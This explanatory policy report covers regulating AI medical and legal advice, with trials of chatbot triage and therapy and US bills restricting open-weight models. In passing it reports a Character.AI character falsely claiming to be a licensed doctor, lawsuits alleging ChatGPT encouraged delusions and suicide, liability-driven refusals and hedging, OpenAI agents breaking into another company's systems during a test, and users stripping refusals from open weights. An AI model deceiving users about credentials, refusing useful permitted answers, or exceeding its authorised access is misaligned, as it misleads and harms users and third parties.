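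Economists have studied how licensing affects prices and quality for decades. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) estimated that licensed workers earn about 18% more than comparable unlicensed ones. *Occupational Licensing* (2015), an Obama White House review for policymakers, found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in nine of eleven studies, but with better quality in only two of twelve. The nearest parallel to medical advice is probably *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016), which compared states that let nurse practitioners work more independently of doctors with states that did not. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3% to 16% and had no detectable effect on infant mortality.

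Licensing can improve quality. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that licensing American midwives in the early twentieth century cut deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Many midwives at the time had no formal training, so there was a lot of room for a basic requirement to improve care. Most of the other studies examine the effects of a state tightening rules for people who are already well trained.

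Neither kind of study compares a licensed person with software. The research supports Roberts on price, since it suggests that restricting a free substitute for a lawyer should help lawyers. It does not settle the question of quality, which depends on whether a chatbot is more like the nurse practitioner or the untrained midwife.

### Disclaimers and liability

Gonzalez argues that a clear notice is not enough to stop people from mistaking chatbots for professionals, and cites a November 2025 test by the television station NBC4. In the test, a Character.AI character gave medical advice and claimed to be a licensed doctor, using a California physician's real license number. The site displayed a disclaimer, but it was of little use because the character contradicted it.

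Even a notice that everyone believes has limited use. It corrects the belief that ChatGPT is a doctor, but it does not help users tell heartburn from a heart attack. People also seem able to act on a chatbot's advice while doubting it. In the Gallup survey, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted AI's health information, yet 14% had skipped a visit because of it.

One objection to liability is that it gives the operator a reason to improve its answers but a stronger reason to stop giving them. Suppose an operator earns one cent from an answer, and one answer in a million leads to a $100,000 judgment. The expected cost of each answer is then ten cents, ten times what it earned. The operator would do better to refuse, even if nearly all the other answers were worth several dollars to the people who asked. Nobody sues over a refusal, so the operator doesn't count the value of the lost answers.

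The numbers are invented, and so far OpenAI has not behaved this way. It launched Health in ChatGPT one day after Winters sued, for both free and paying users. But Winters's claim is untested, and injured people seldom sue. A statute that made a whole class of answers unlawful would be a much clearer threat. The first text of S7263 would have done so regardless of whether the operator had been careful, so testing the chatbot thoroughly would have been no defense. A committee of the New York State Bar Association supported the bill but warned in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) that the bill's breadth could chill legitimate uses. The committee preferred separate rules for each profession, starting with those where mistakes do the most damage.

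Instead of refusing, an operator could also protect itself by ending every answer with advice to see a professional. This does little harm to users who have a doctor, but it is nearly useless to those who came to the chatbot because they don't have one.

### Designs short of a ban

Several alternatives would restrict chatbots less than a ban on advice. The table shows how each would apply to the wrong heartburn answer and the tenant's correct court claim.

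| Design | The wrong heartburn answer | The correct court claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on posing as a professional | Still lawful | Still lawful |
| Disclosure that the user is talking to AI | Still lawful, with a notice | Still lawful, with a notice |
| Liability for negligent answers | The operator pays if it was careless and the user was hurt | Lawful, but a cautious operator may refuse |
| Certification of the tool | Less likely, if the test is a good one | Unavailable until a tool passes |
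| Sandbox | Possible only from an approved company, under supervision | Available only from an approved company |

Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has forbidden AI systems to imply that they hold a health care license. Neither such a ban nor a disclosure rule stops bad advice, but the ban is fairly easy to enforce, because a chatbot's claim to be a psychiatrist identifies which licensing board should investigate. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences pointed out that SB 903, as it stood in April, lacked this advantage, because any of four boards might have been responsible if a chatbot offered therapy without naming a profession.

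A duty of quality, meaning liability for careless answers, is the design that most directly targets the harm. Wright asked Congress for something close to this, a framework of accountability for inaccurate or inappropriate advice. Courts would have to decide what counts as careless. Operators will be cautious if courts hold a chatbot to the standard of a competent doctor, but if courts compare it with other chatbots, a whole industry could give equally bad advice and nobody would be liable. Lawsuits are also too expensive for small losses, so a tenant who loses a $1,500 deposit through bad advice probably won't sue. This duty should still preserve more useful advice than the first S7263 would have, because an operator could defend itself by showing that it took care.

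Certification would test the tool before the public uses it. Wright would model it on digital therapeutics, which are prescription apps that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as medical devices for specific conditions such as insomnia. OpenAI objects that the FDA's disease-by-disease approach could require evidence on every possible disease for a general chatbot. Certification would also slow the release of new models. Winters was using GPT-4o in 2025, and a year later OpenAI's health feature ran on GPT-5.5 Instant for free users and GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ones. A certificate would therefore have to specify the model and might expire within months. For a local model, it would cover only the file the examiners tested, not a copy that someone had since fine-tuned.

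Utah has gone furthest with sandboxes, programs in which a state relaxes its rules for approved companies and watches the results. Since 2020, Utah's Supreme Court has let approved companies offer legal services through nonlawyers or software if they report data on complaints. A separate state office makes similar agreements with AI companies. In January 2026, that office began a trial in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots also gives companies a defense against charges of unlicensed practice if they file a safety policy with the state and follow it.

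A sandbox produces evidence that the other designs do not, but it is slow and small in scale. It suits a company that has one narrow product and is patient enough to negotiate with regulators. The maker of a general chatbot that answers legal, medical and mental health questions would need permission from several regulators, and a person running Gemma at home has no company to apply on their behalf.

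## Whether AI advice helps or harms the people who use it

A chatbot that answers medical questions correctly in tests can still leave the people who use it no better informed. Studies of the model alone are therefore weak evidence of whether the public benefits, and few studies include members of the public.

### The Oxford trial

The most careful of these studies is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial led from the University of Oxford. In it, 1,298 adults in Britain imagined having certain symptoms. They had to choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, and four others had listed the possible conditions.

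The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's open-weight Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

The models nearly always named a relevant condition when they read a whole scenario, but most of that success disappeared when a person consulted them about it. The middle figure below is the average for the three models.

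| Where a relevant condition appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model's answer after reading the full scenario | 95% |
| The model's conversation with a participant | 69% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 35% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that nearly half of the control group named one. The chatbots made no measurable difference to participants' choice of action, which matters more to a sick person. Only 43% of all participants' answers were right, and the wrong ones tended to treat the symptoms as less serious than they were. The models on their own chose correctly 56% of the time.

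The first loss in the table came largely from what people typed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the opening message left out information the model needed. Seven of those 16 users added more information later. Doctors are trained to ask for such details because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

The second loss came when participants read the replies. An average conversation included 2.2 possible conditions, about a third of them correct. The participants' own lists were hardly more accurate, at 39%, so people were barely able to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

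The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar words, but one chatbot told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. The second, who got the right answer, had described the headache as sudden and the worst ever. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean said in The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

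The trial has limits. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25, and someone with real chest pain might read the reply more carefully, or less. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which a search engine works well. The biggest limit now is the age of the data, which the researchers collected between August and October 2024. According to *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), the free versions of the two most popular chatbots were running Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna by October 2026.

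Newer models are better at medicine. In June 2026 OpenAI said that the free version of ChatGPT had caught up with its strongest models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). But the old models in the Oxford trial already scored 95% alone, so their medical knowledge wasn't the problem. To help users more, a new model would have to ask better questions and explain its answers better. Exam scores don't measure those skills. On some scenarios, the models scored over 80% on related licensing-exam questions while their users scored under 20%. Tests with simulated patients in place of the participants didn't predict the human results well either.

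### Trials with real users since then

Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with 2026 models. The closest study is a Chinese trial in which 6,360 lay people judged a written case unaided, then judged it again after using either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. Its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists the trial as completed in July 2025, but the results apparently have not been published.

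*SymptomAI* (2026), which describes a symptom-checking chatbot built on Google's Gemini, provides some evidence on the first of the two losses. On short, tidy cases written to test symptom checkers, Gemini included the right diagnosis among its top five 91.5% of the time. In 1,228 conversations with lay people, the figure was 72.6%. The drop is close to the one in the Oxford trial, although the conversations also involved different and probably harder cases. These figures don't show whether users came away with the right diagnosis.

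The largest experiment with real patients took place at a public hospital in China in 2025. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments and compared them with patients of the same doctors who got no offer. The study covered more than 10,000 visits. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, but the offer still changed their care:

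| Outcome | Without the offer | Change with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Patient received a prescription | 87% | Down 4.6 points |
| Visit included a diagnostic test | 23% | Up 2.7 points |
| Patient returned within two weeks | Not stated | Down 1.2 points, barely significant |

If the offer affected only the people who took it up, the effect on actual users was about six times as large, a 27-point fall in prescriptions (4.6 ÷ 0.17). A possible reason is that, in the logged conversations, the chatbot attached a caution to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to be sued over a harmful drug than over an unnecessary test.

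It is unclear whether these patients were better off. Chinese doctors are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so some of the prescriptions the patients did not receive were probably unnecessary, but others may have been needed. Patients offered the chatbot were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though doctors found them easier to communicate with. All the patients were about to see a doctor, so the experiment cannot show how a chatbot affects people who don't have one.

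The same is true of most other recent trials. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot, or not, before seeing a specialist. The chatbot shortened consultations and improved coordination, according to Chen and colleagues. Google invited 5,960 American adults to join a study of chatbots that help patients prepare for medical visits. Those who used the purpose-built versions more often felt ready for their appointment than those who used a plain chatbot (*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026)), but the study had no group that went without AI. In another Google study, which had no comparison group, a chatbot took medical histories from 98 clinic patients while physicians watched. The physicians never had to stop a conversation on safety grounds, though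 they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

### Tests of advice on urgency

When people ask an AI whether to seek care, the important skill is triage, or judging how urgently a person needs treatment. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's health product soon after its launch. They wrote 60 cases and produced 960 prompts by varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. News reports focused on the finding that in 52% of emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency room immediately.

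That figure rests on only two illnesses. The chatbot underrated a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. In a separate test of textbook emergencies such as stroke and meningitis, it underrated none of 128. Pooling all the emergencies would lower the rate to 17%. These results suggest that ChatGPT Health recognized dramatic emergencies reliably but often missed one that was still developing.

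The test also made the chatbot choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. OpenAI objected that the product is meant for back-and-forth conversation. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six other models, but not to ChatGPT Health. With the original prompt, 17% of the models' responses to the emergency cases underrated the urgency. When the models could answer in their own words, the figure rose to 50%, but all the answers counted as underrating the urgency told the patient to get care the same day, which the scale ranked below an emergency. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option in 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could write freely.

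So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, and nobody has a good one. The objection about format has less force against another finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues, about a banner that directs suicidal users to a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 versions of the case. When the researchers added normal blood-test results, it appeared in none, although normal results are no reason to withhold a crisis number.

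Two later benchmarks suggest that newer models still have the weaknesses that hurt users in the Oxford trial. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) gave 11 models patients' accounts in stages. When the right step was to ask for more information, only a third of the replies clearly did so. The models had been told to be brief, safe and action-oriented, which may have discouraged questions. When one user wrote only that they felt dizzy, ChatGPT-5.5 replied with first-aid advice, more than a dozen reasons to call 911 and a list of common causes, and put its questions at the end, where a dizzy person may not reach them. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) found that even strong models changed their triage advice when the wording changed in medically unimportant ways.

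The NOHARM study, another widely quoted test, measured the share of cases in which a model's recommendations could have caused severe harm. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports that this share ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. The cases began as questions from family doctors to specialists, so they were harder than most of what the public asks. An error rate for AI is also hard to judge without the error rate of the alternative, and the study's first version found that the best models gave safer recommendations than generalist physicians did on the same cases.

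A small British pilot compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the health service's own online symptom checker (*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*). Both chatbots recognized all five emergencies among the pilot's ten cases and sometimes recommended more care than necessary for the other five. Ten cases are far too few to rank the three tools.

### Therapy chatbots

The evidence of benefit is better for therapy, at least when the chatbot is designed for it and supervised. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, while the others were put on a waiting list. A Dartmouth team had trained Therabot on therapy conversations written by experts.

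Most news reports cited a 51% fall in depression symptoms. After eight weeks, depressed users of Therabot had improved by an average of 7.9 points on a 27-point questionnaire. But people on the waiting list had improved by 4.2 points, as depressed people often do with time, so Therabot itself contributed about 3.7 points, which is still a worthwhile effect.

A waiting list is a reasonable comparison for people who cannot find a therapist, but it does not show how Therabot compares with a therapist. People who know they are waiting for treatment may also put off looking for help elsewhere. Staff read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. No clinician monitors conversations with ChatGPT or a model running at home, so the trial does not show that either would be as safe.

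A larger trial of ordinary personal advice, *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau et al., 2025), was less encouraging. About 2,300 people in Britain had 20-minute conversations, most of them with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships. About three-quarters of those who got advice later said they had followed it. After two to three weeks, their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted with the model about hobbies. People may be more skeptical in daily life. In the survey *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025), 30 of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information had followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines or social media. Only 12 had checked it against another source.

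Illinois and Nevada have restricted AI therapy since the summer of 2025, long enough for a before-and-after study, but none seems to have appeared. A study could compare emergency visits for self-harm, calls to crisis lines and demand for therapists in Illinois with the same figures in neighboring states. It might well find no effect, because these laws mainly affect products sold as therapy. Ash, an AI therapy app, blocked users in Illinois after the law passed, while ChatGPT stayed available there. If Ash's users switched to ChatGPT, the law moved them from a specialized product to a general one, and statewide figures probably wouldn't show whether that helped or hurt them.

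### Legal help

The case for unmet need is strongest in legal advice, but the evidence on whether AI helps is weakest there. No published trial seems to have tested whether giving people without lawyers a chatbot helps them keep their home or recover their money. Existing research covers error rates, lay people's opinions of the advice, and court records.

The most cited error rates are old. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports 2024 tests of research tools sold to lawyers, which invented or misstated law in 17% to 33% of answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4. In October 2025 the testing firm Vals AI reported that about 80% of ChatGPT's answers to a set of legal research questions were accurate, compared with about 70% of lawyers' answers. Newer models are probably better still. But the questions in such tests come from professionals, who state the relevant facts.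 A tenant may not know to mention the date on an eviction notice, and patients in the Oxford trial had the same problem.

Lay people also seem to find the advice persuasive. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) found that people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from a lawyer when they did not know the source.

Research by Shah and Levy (2026), cited by Chen and colleagues, found that generative AI had substantially increased the number of people representing themselves in federal civil cases. Some of them presumably had good claims and couldn't afford a lawyer, while others may resemble the woman in Nippon Life's complaint, who tried to reopen a settled case. The researcher Damien Charlotin has collected hundreds of decisions in which courts caught AI-invented material, usually citations to cases that don't exist. Many of the people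 who submitted it had no lawyer. The collection can't be used to calculate an error rate because it omits filings with correct citations, which judges have no reason to mention. Neither source shows how often these litigants won.

### What cases of harm can show

The best-documented medical injury involves a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital believing his neighbor was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and stayed for three weeks. The bromide in his blood was more than 200 times the normal limit (Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*).

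*Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) infers from the dates that the man had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none repeated the mistake, although he thought they left out things a user would need to know. Evidence of harm, like the results of the trials, goes out of date as models change.

Lawsuits describe more serious harm. Besides the Raine and Winters cases, OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicides or failed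 to discourage them. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

If the transcripts in these complaints are genuine and complete, they are good evidence that ChatGPT can produce such replies despite its safeguards. It is harder to establish that a reply caused a death, because many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide were already at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died without ChatGPT, and it may have talked others out of suicide, but a count of lawsuits doesn't measure either group.

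You can't tell how common harm is from the number of lawsuits, either. Suppose ChatGPT's answers seriously harmed one in a million of the 300 million people who ask it about health each week. That would be 300 people a week, or more than 15,000 a year, and almost none of them would sue. A few dozen lawsuits are consistent with that rate, and also with one a hundred times lower. Stories of chatbots correctly diagnosing people after their doctors had failed don't show how often chatbots are right, since nobody counts the people they misled.

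OpenAI could gather much better evidence than either kind of anecdote, because it holds the conversations and could ask a random sample of consenting users what happened next. A court could also order it to hand over logs, which would at least show how often ChatGPT gives a particular kind of dangerous answer.

### What people would have done otherwise

A chatbot's advice helps someone if it leaves them better off than they would have been without it. Without a chatbot, a Londoner with a headache might read the health service's website, while a tenant whom legal aid has turned away may have nowhere else to get advice. The table lists the studies that come closest to making this comparison for each kind of question.

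| Question | Likely alternative | Closest study | Result for the AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do I need a doctor for this?" | Web search | Bean and colleagues, 2024 models | No better at choosing care; worse at naming the condition |
| "What should I ask at my appointment?" | Going in unprepared | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | Fewer prescriptions, more tests, unclear effect on health |
| "How do I cope with my depression?" | Waiting for a therapist | Heinz and colleagues, supervised chatbot | Fewer symptoms |
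| "What should I do about my job?" | Thinking it over alone | Luettgau and colleagues, GPT-4o | No lasting change in well-being |
| "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" | A court's help page, or giving up | None | Unknown |

The Oxford trial tested medical advice, so it isn't direct evidence for restricting legal advice. Therabot is a different chatbot from ChatGPT, so its results don't directly support using ChatGPT as a therapist. The alternative to AI advice also varies from person to person. Web search was a strong alternative in the Oxford trial, where everyone could read English and use the internet. It would be weaker for someone who can't turn a symptom into a search term.

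Repeating the Oxford trial with current models would be the quickest improvement, and it would not be expensive. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average success rate of the two groups and d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. A trial of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of d. Detecting an improvement from 43% correct decisions to 50% would take about 800 people in each group. The Oxford team paid its participants less than £3,000 in total.

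Rare injuries are much harder to study. If one person in 10,000 suffered serious harm without the chatbot and two in 10,000 with it, a study would need 240,000 people per group by the same formula. No university is likely to recruit that many, but OpenAI has more than a thousand times as many health users every week.

Such a trial would test whether offering a chatbot helps, but the legislative dispute is over whether people would be better off if a chatbot that already answers them had to stop. To test this, an operator could randomly assign consenting users to versions of the same model that answer normally, give only general information, or decline and refer the user to a professional. Researchers would then follow everyone for a few months and record missed diagnoses, unnecessary visits and costs. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) used a similar three-way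 design, in which participants had ChatGPT-5.5, a human adviser or no adviser. However, they were deciding how much of a lottery prize to give to charity, and the human advisers were other participants, not experts.

For legal help, organizations that turn people away could run the trial by offering a random half of them a chatbot and the other half a good printed guide, then looking up the outcomes in court records. Greiner and colleagues (2013) tested lawyers in a similar way in a Massachusetts eviction study, randomly offering some tenants full representation and others only limited help. About two-thirds of the first group kept their homes, compared with about a third of the second. A chatbot that achieved even a fraction of that gain would be valuable to the tenants whom legal aid now turns away.

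## Proposals to restrict or ban open-weight models

A model run at home has no outside operator to regulate, so proposals on open-weight models would instead cover training a model, publishing its weights, importing them or hosting the model for customers. A few would also cover people who have a copy of the weights.

A category ban covers all open-weight models, or all from one country, whatever they can do. A conditional ban covers only models that fail a test or exceed a set level of dangerous ability. For example, a category ban on Chinese models would prohibit a small menu-translation model from a company in Hangzhou, while a conditional ban would allow it but might block a far more capable model from California. However, a condition that no downloadable model can meet has the same effect as a category ban.

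### Senator Hawley's bill on Chinese AI

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, proposed the clearest category ban in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable model had sent American technology shares down. The stated purpose of his bill, S. 321 (U.S. Senate, 2025), is to prohibit Americans "from advancing artificial intelligence capabilities within the People's Republic of China". Much of the bill concerns American help for Chinese laboratories. According to AGORA's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, a summary in a database of AI laws, the bill would bar Americans from AI research, development and technology transfer with Chinese "entities of concern" and restrict Americans' financial interests in them. The Secretary of Commerce would enforce it.

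But the bill would ban importing AI technology from China as well as exporting it there, according to *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, from Senator Hawley's office. The Latin Times reported that Americans who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could therefore face up to 20 years in prison or a $1 million fine. Those are the maximum criminal penalties in the federal export-control statute, which apply only to willful violations.

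A download may not count as an import, despite what the headlines suggested. In 2015 a federal appeals court held, in a case about digital models of teeth, that a trade agency's power over imported "articles" did not extend to electronic files. Hawley's bill covers technology and intellectual property, terms that fit a file of weights much better than "articles" does. If a court decided that these terms cover weights, a person who downloaded a DeepSeek model from a server in China would be an importer. But if the file was already on a Hugging Face server in Virginia, the download would cross no border, and the importer would probably be whoever uploaded it.

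A ban on importing a model also wouldn't ban running it, so someone who had downloaded the weights before the law took effect could apparently keep using them. A court would have to decide whether Unsloth's compressed copy of Qwen4, or a version that an American had fine-tuned, was still a product of China.

The bill was referred to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and wtfvote.us' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* lists no later action. Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when a new Congress convenes in January 2027. *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (Gupta and Reddie, 2025) called it a "sweeping attempt" to cut American AI off from Chinese influence and argued that it would weaken the United States technically.

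Narrower rules on Chinese AI have had more success. Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. These rules apply to public employees at work and do not affect what they run on their own computers.

### The ENFORCE Act

Members of both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act in the House in May 2024. It would have let the Commerce Department require a license to export certain AI systems from the United States, whereas Hawley's proposal would ban imports of Chinese models. A committee approved the ENFORCE Act 43–3, but the House never voted on it.

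Critics of the ENFORCE Act feared that it would become a ban on open weights, although it was not written as one. Anyone abroad can download a file from a public page, so a developer that posts weights on Hugging Face is arguably exporting them to every country at once. The developer cannot apply for a license for each recipient because it does not know who they will be. On that reading, a license requirement for a particular model would amount to a ban on publishing it.

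However, the bill would only have given the department a power, and officials might have chosen not to use it that way. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights of the most advanced models, which excluded models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, after the Beijing company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3, officials in Washington again talked about restricting Chinese open-weight models. Masnick (2026), who writes for the technology site Techdirt and opposes the idea, thought the officials' arguments were nearly identical to those for banning TikTok.

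Such a restriction could work like the TikTok law Congress passed in 2024, which barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing or updating the app, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. It put no duty on users. A similar law for Chinese models would apply to Hugging Face and the cloud providers. People who had already downloaded Kimi K3 could keep it, and it would still work because, unlike TikTok, it doesn't depend on its maker's servers.

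The chipmaker Nvidia organized an open letter, dated July 24, that opposed limits on open-weight models, mainly because such limits would damage American AI. According to Masnick, OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but signed within days, after their absence drew attention. Anthropic did not sign but said it also opposed a blanket ban.

In August the administration set out a framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but it exempted American open models. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a developer cannot withdraw an open model if a problem is found after release. It makes more sense as a way to help American developers compete with Chinese ones. Like Hawley's bill, the exemption was based on a model's country of origin rather than its capabilities.

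No ban on Chinese models appears to have followed. By September, the debate in Washington had shifted to whether anyone should build more capable models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump on September 29. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

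The White House has since become more demanding. In October it announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). The force has given frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*) write that the administration now in effect requires approval before release.

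### Bills that would let the government block a model

Three bills would give the government a legal power to stop dangerous models. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated. They differ in who does the testing and what a developer must show:

- The revised FRONTIER Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that check a developer's work.
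- The MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Targeted News Service dates its introduction by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, to December 3, 2026.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even the companies' own staff. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

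SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties: Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on December 2. They have not introduced the bill.

All three proposals would ban release unless certain conditions are met, and for an open-weight developer, release means publishing the weights. If MONITOR had been law when Amazon finished Ergo, and Ergo had counted as advanced, Amazon would have needed approval before posting it. Under SAFE, federal evaluators would have tested Ergo first, and Amazon could have published it if it passed.

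Much would therefore depend on how testers treated the model's safeguards. They could ask the model for help with a weapon and record whether it refused. That is a sensible test of a hosted model but a poor one of an open-weight model, whose users can remove the refusals. Testers could instead remove the refusals first and measure what the model can do. A highly capable model might pass the first test and fail the second. The choice of test might matter more to open-weight developers than anything else in the bills, and a regulator could make it in a technical document that few people read.

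SAFE would also regulate training by letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The center could also limit what goes into developing a model, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to forbid fully automated AI research.

Most of SAFE would take effect only 18 months after it became law, a delay some consider its biggest problem. If the bill were signed in March 2027, most of it would apply from September 2028, and any weights published in the meantime would stay in circulation. The exception is a power to issue emergency orders, which would start almost at once. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes it as a targeted power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*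 (2026). Against an open-weight model, such an order could only stop the developer from distributing more copies.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could restrict a model that the federal government had approved. Earlier proposals would have limited state laws. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have suspended them for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to combine an override of state AI laws with a power to block models and a duty of care for AI companies. An override would at least give open-weight developers a single set of rules to follow.

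According to Roll Call (2026), the June draft put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. That threshold would cover Google, Meta, Amazon and Alibaba, but not a well-funded start-up that gave away a powerful model before it had any sales, or the volunteers who compress and fine-tune other people's models.

Under a proposal circulated by Anthropic, the government could block the launch of a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the leaked draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make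 a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. The law would also have to define "escape" as something the model does by itself, because every open-weight model leaves its developer's control on the day of release.

### Copies the developer no longer controls

A bill that sets conditions on open-weight models can amount to a ban if it makes developers responsible for every copy. A bipartisan House proposal for an AI "kill switch" raises this problem most directly. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, companies covered by the bill would need the technical means to stop a model, cut off users and shut the system down completely. Regulators could order anything from slowing a model to ending its operation. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for violations and up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency shutdown order.

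Meta could comply with such an order for its own chatbot, but not for the copies of Muse Glimmer on home computers. If the bill's duties extended to those copies, no company it covered could safely publish weights, and the law would in effect ban open-weight models as a category.

California's legislature faced the same problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill covering the most expensive models. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, required developers to be able to shut down only the models and copies they controlled. A similar limit in the federal bill would protect open-weight developers, but the kill switch would then not work on open-weight models.

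Liability is also hard to assign when users alter a model. Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is clearly aimed at cases such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Suppose instead that somebody downloads Amazon's Ergo, removes its refusals, gives it internet access and asks it to earn some money, and it empties a stranger's bank account. Amazon did not intend the theft, and perhaps the user didn't either. Whether Amazon would have to pay depends on whether the altered copy still counts as its model.

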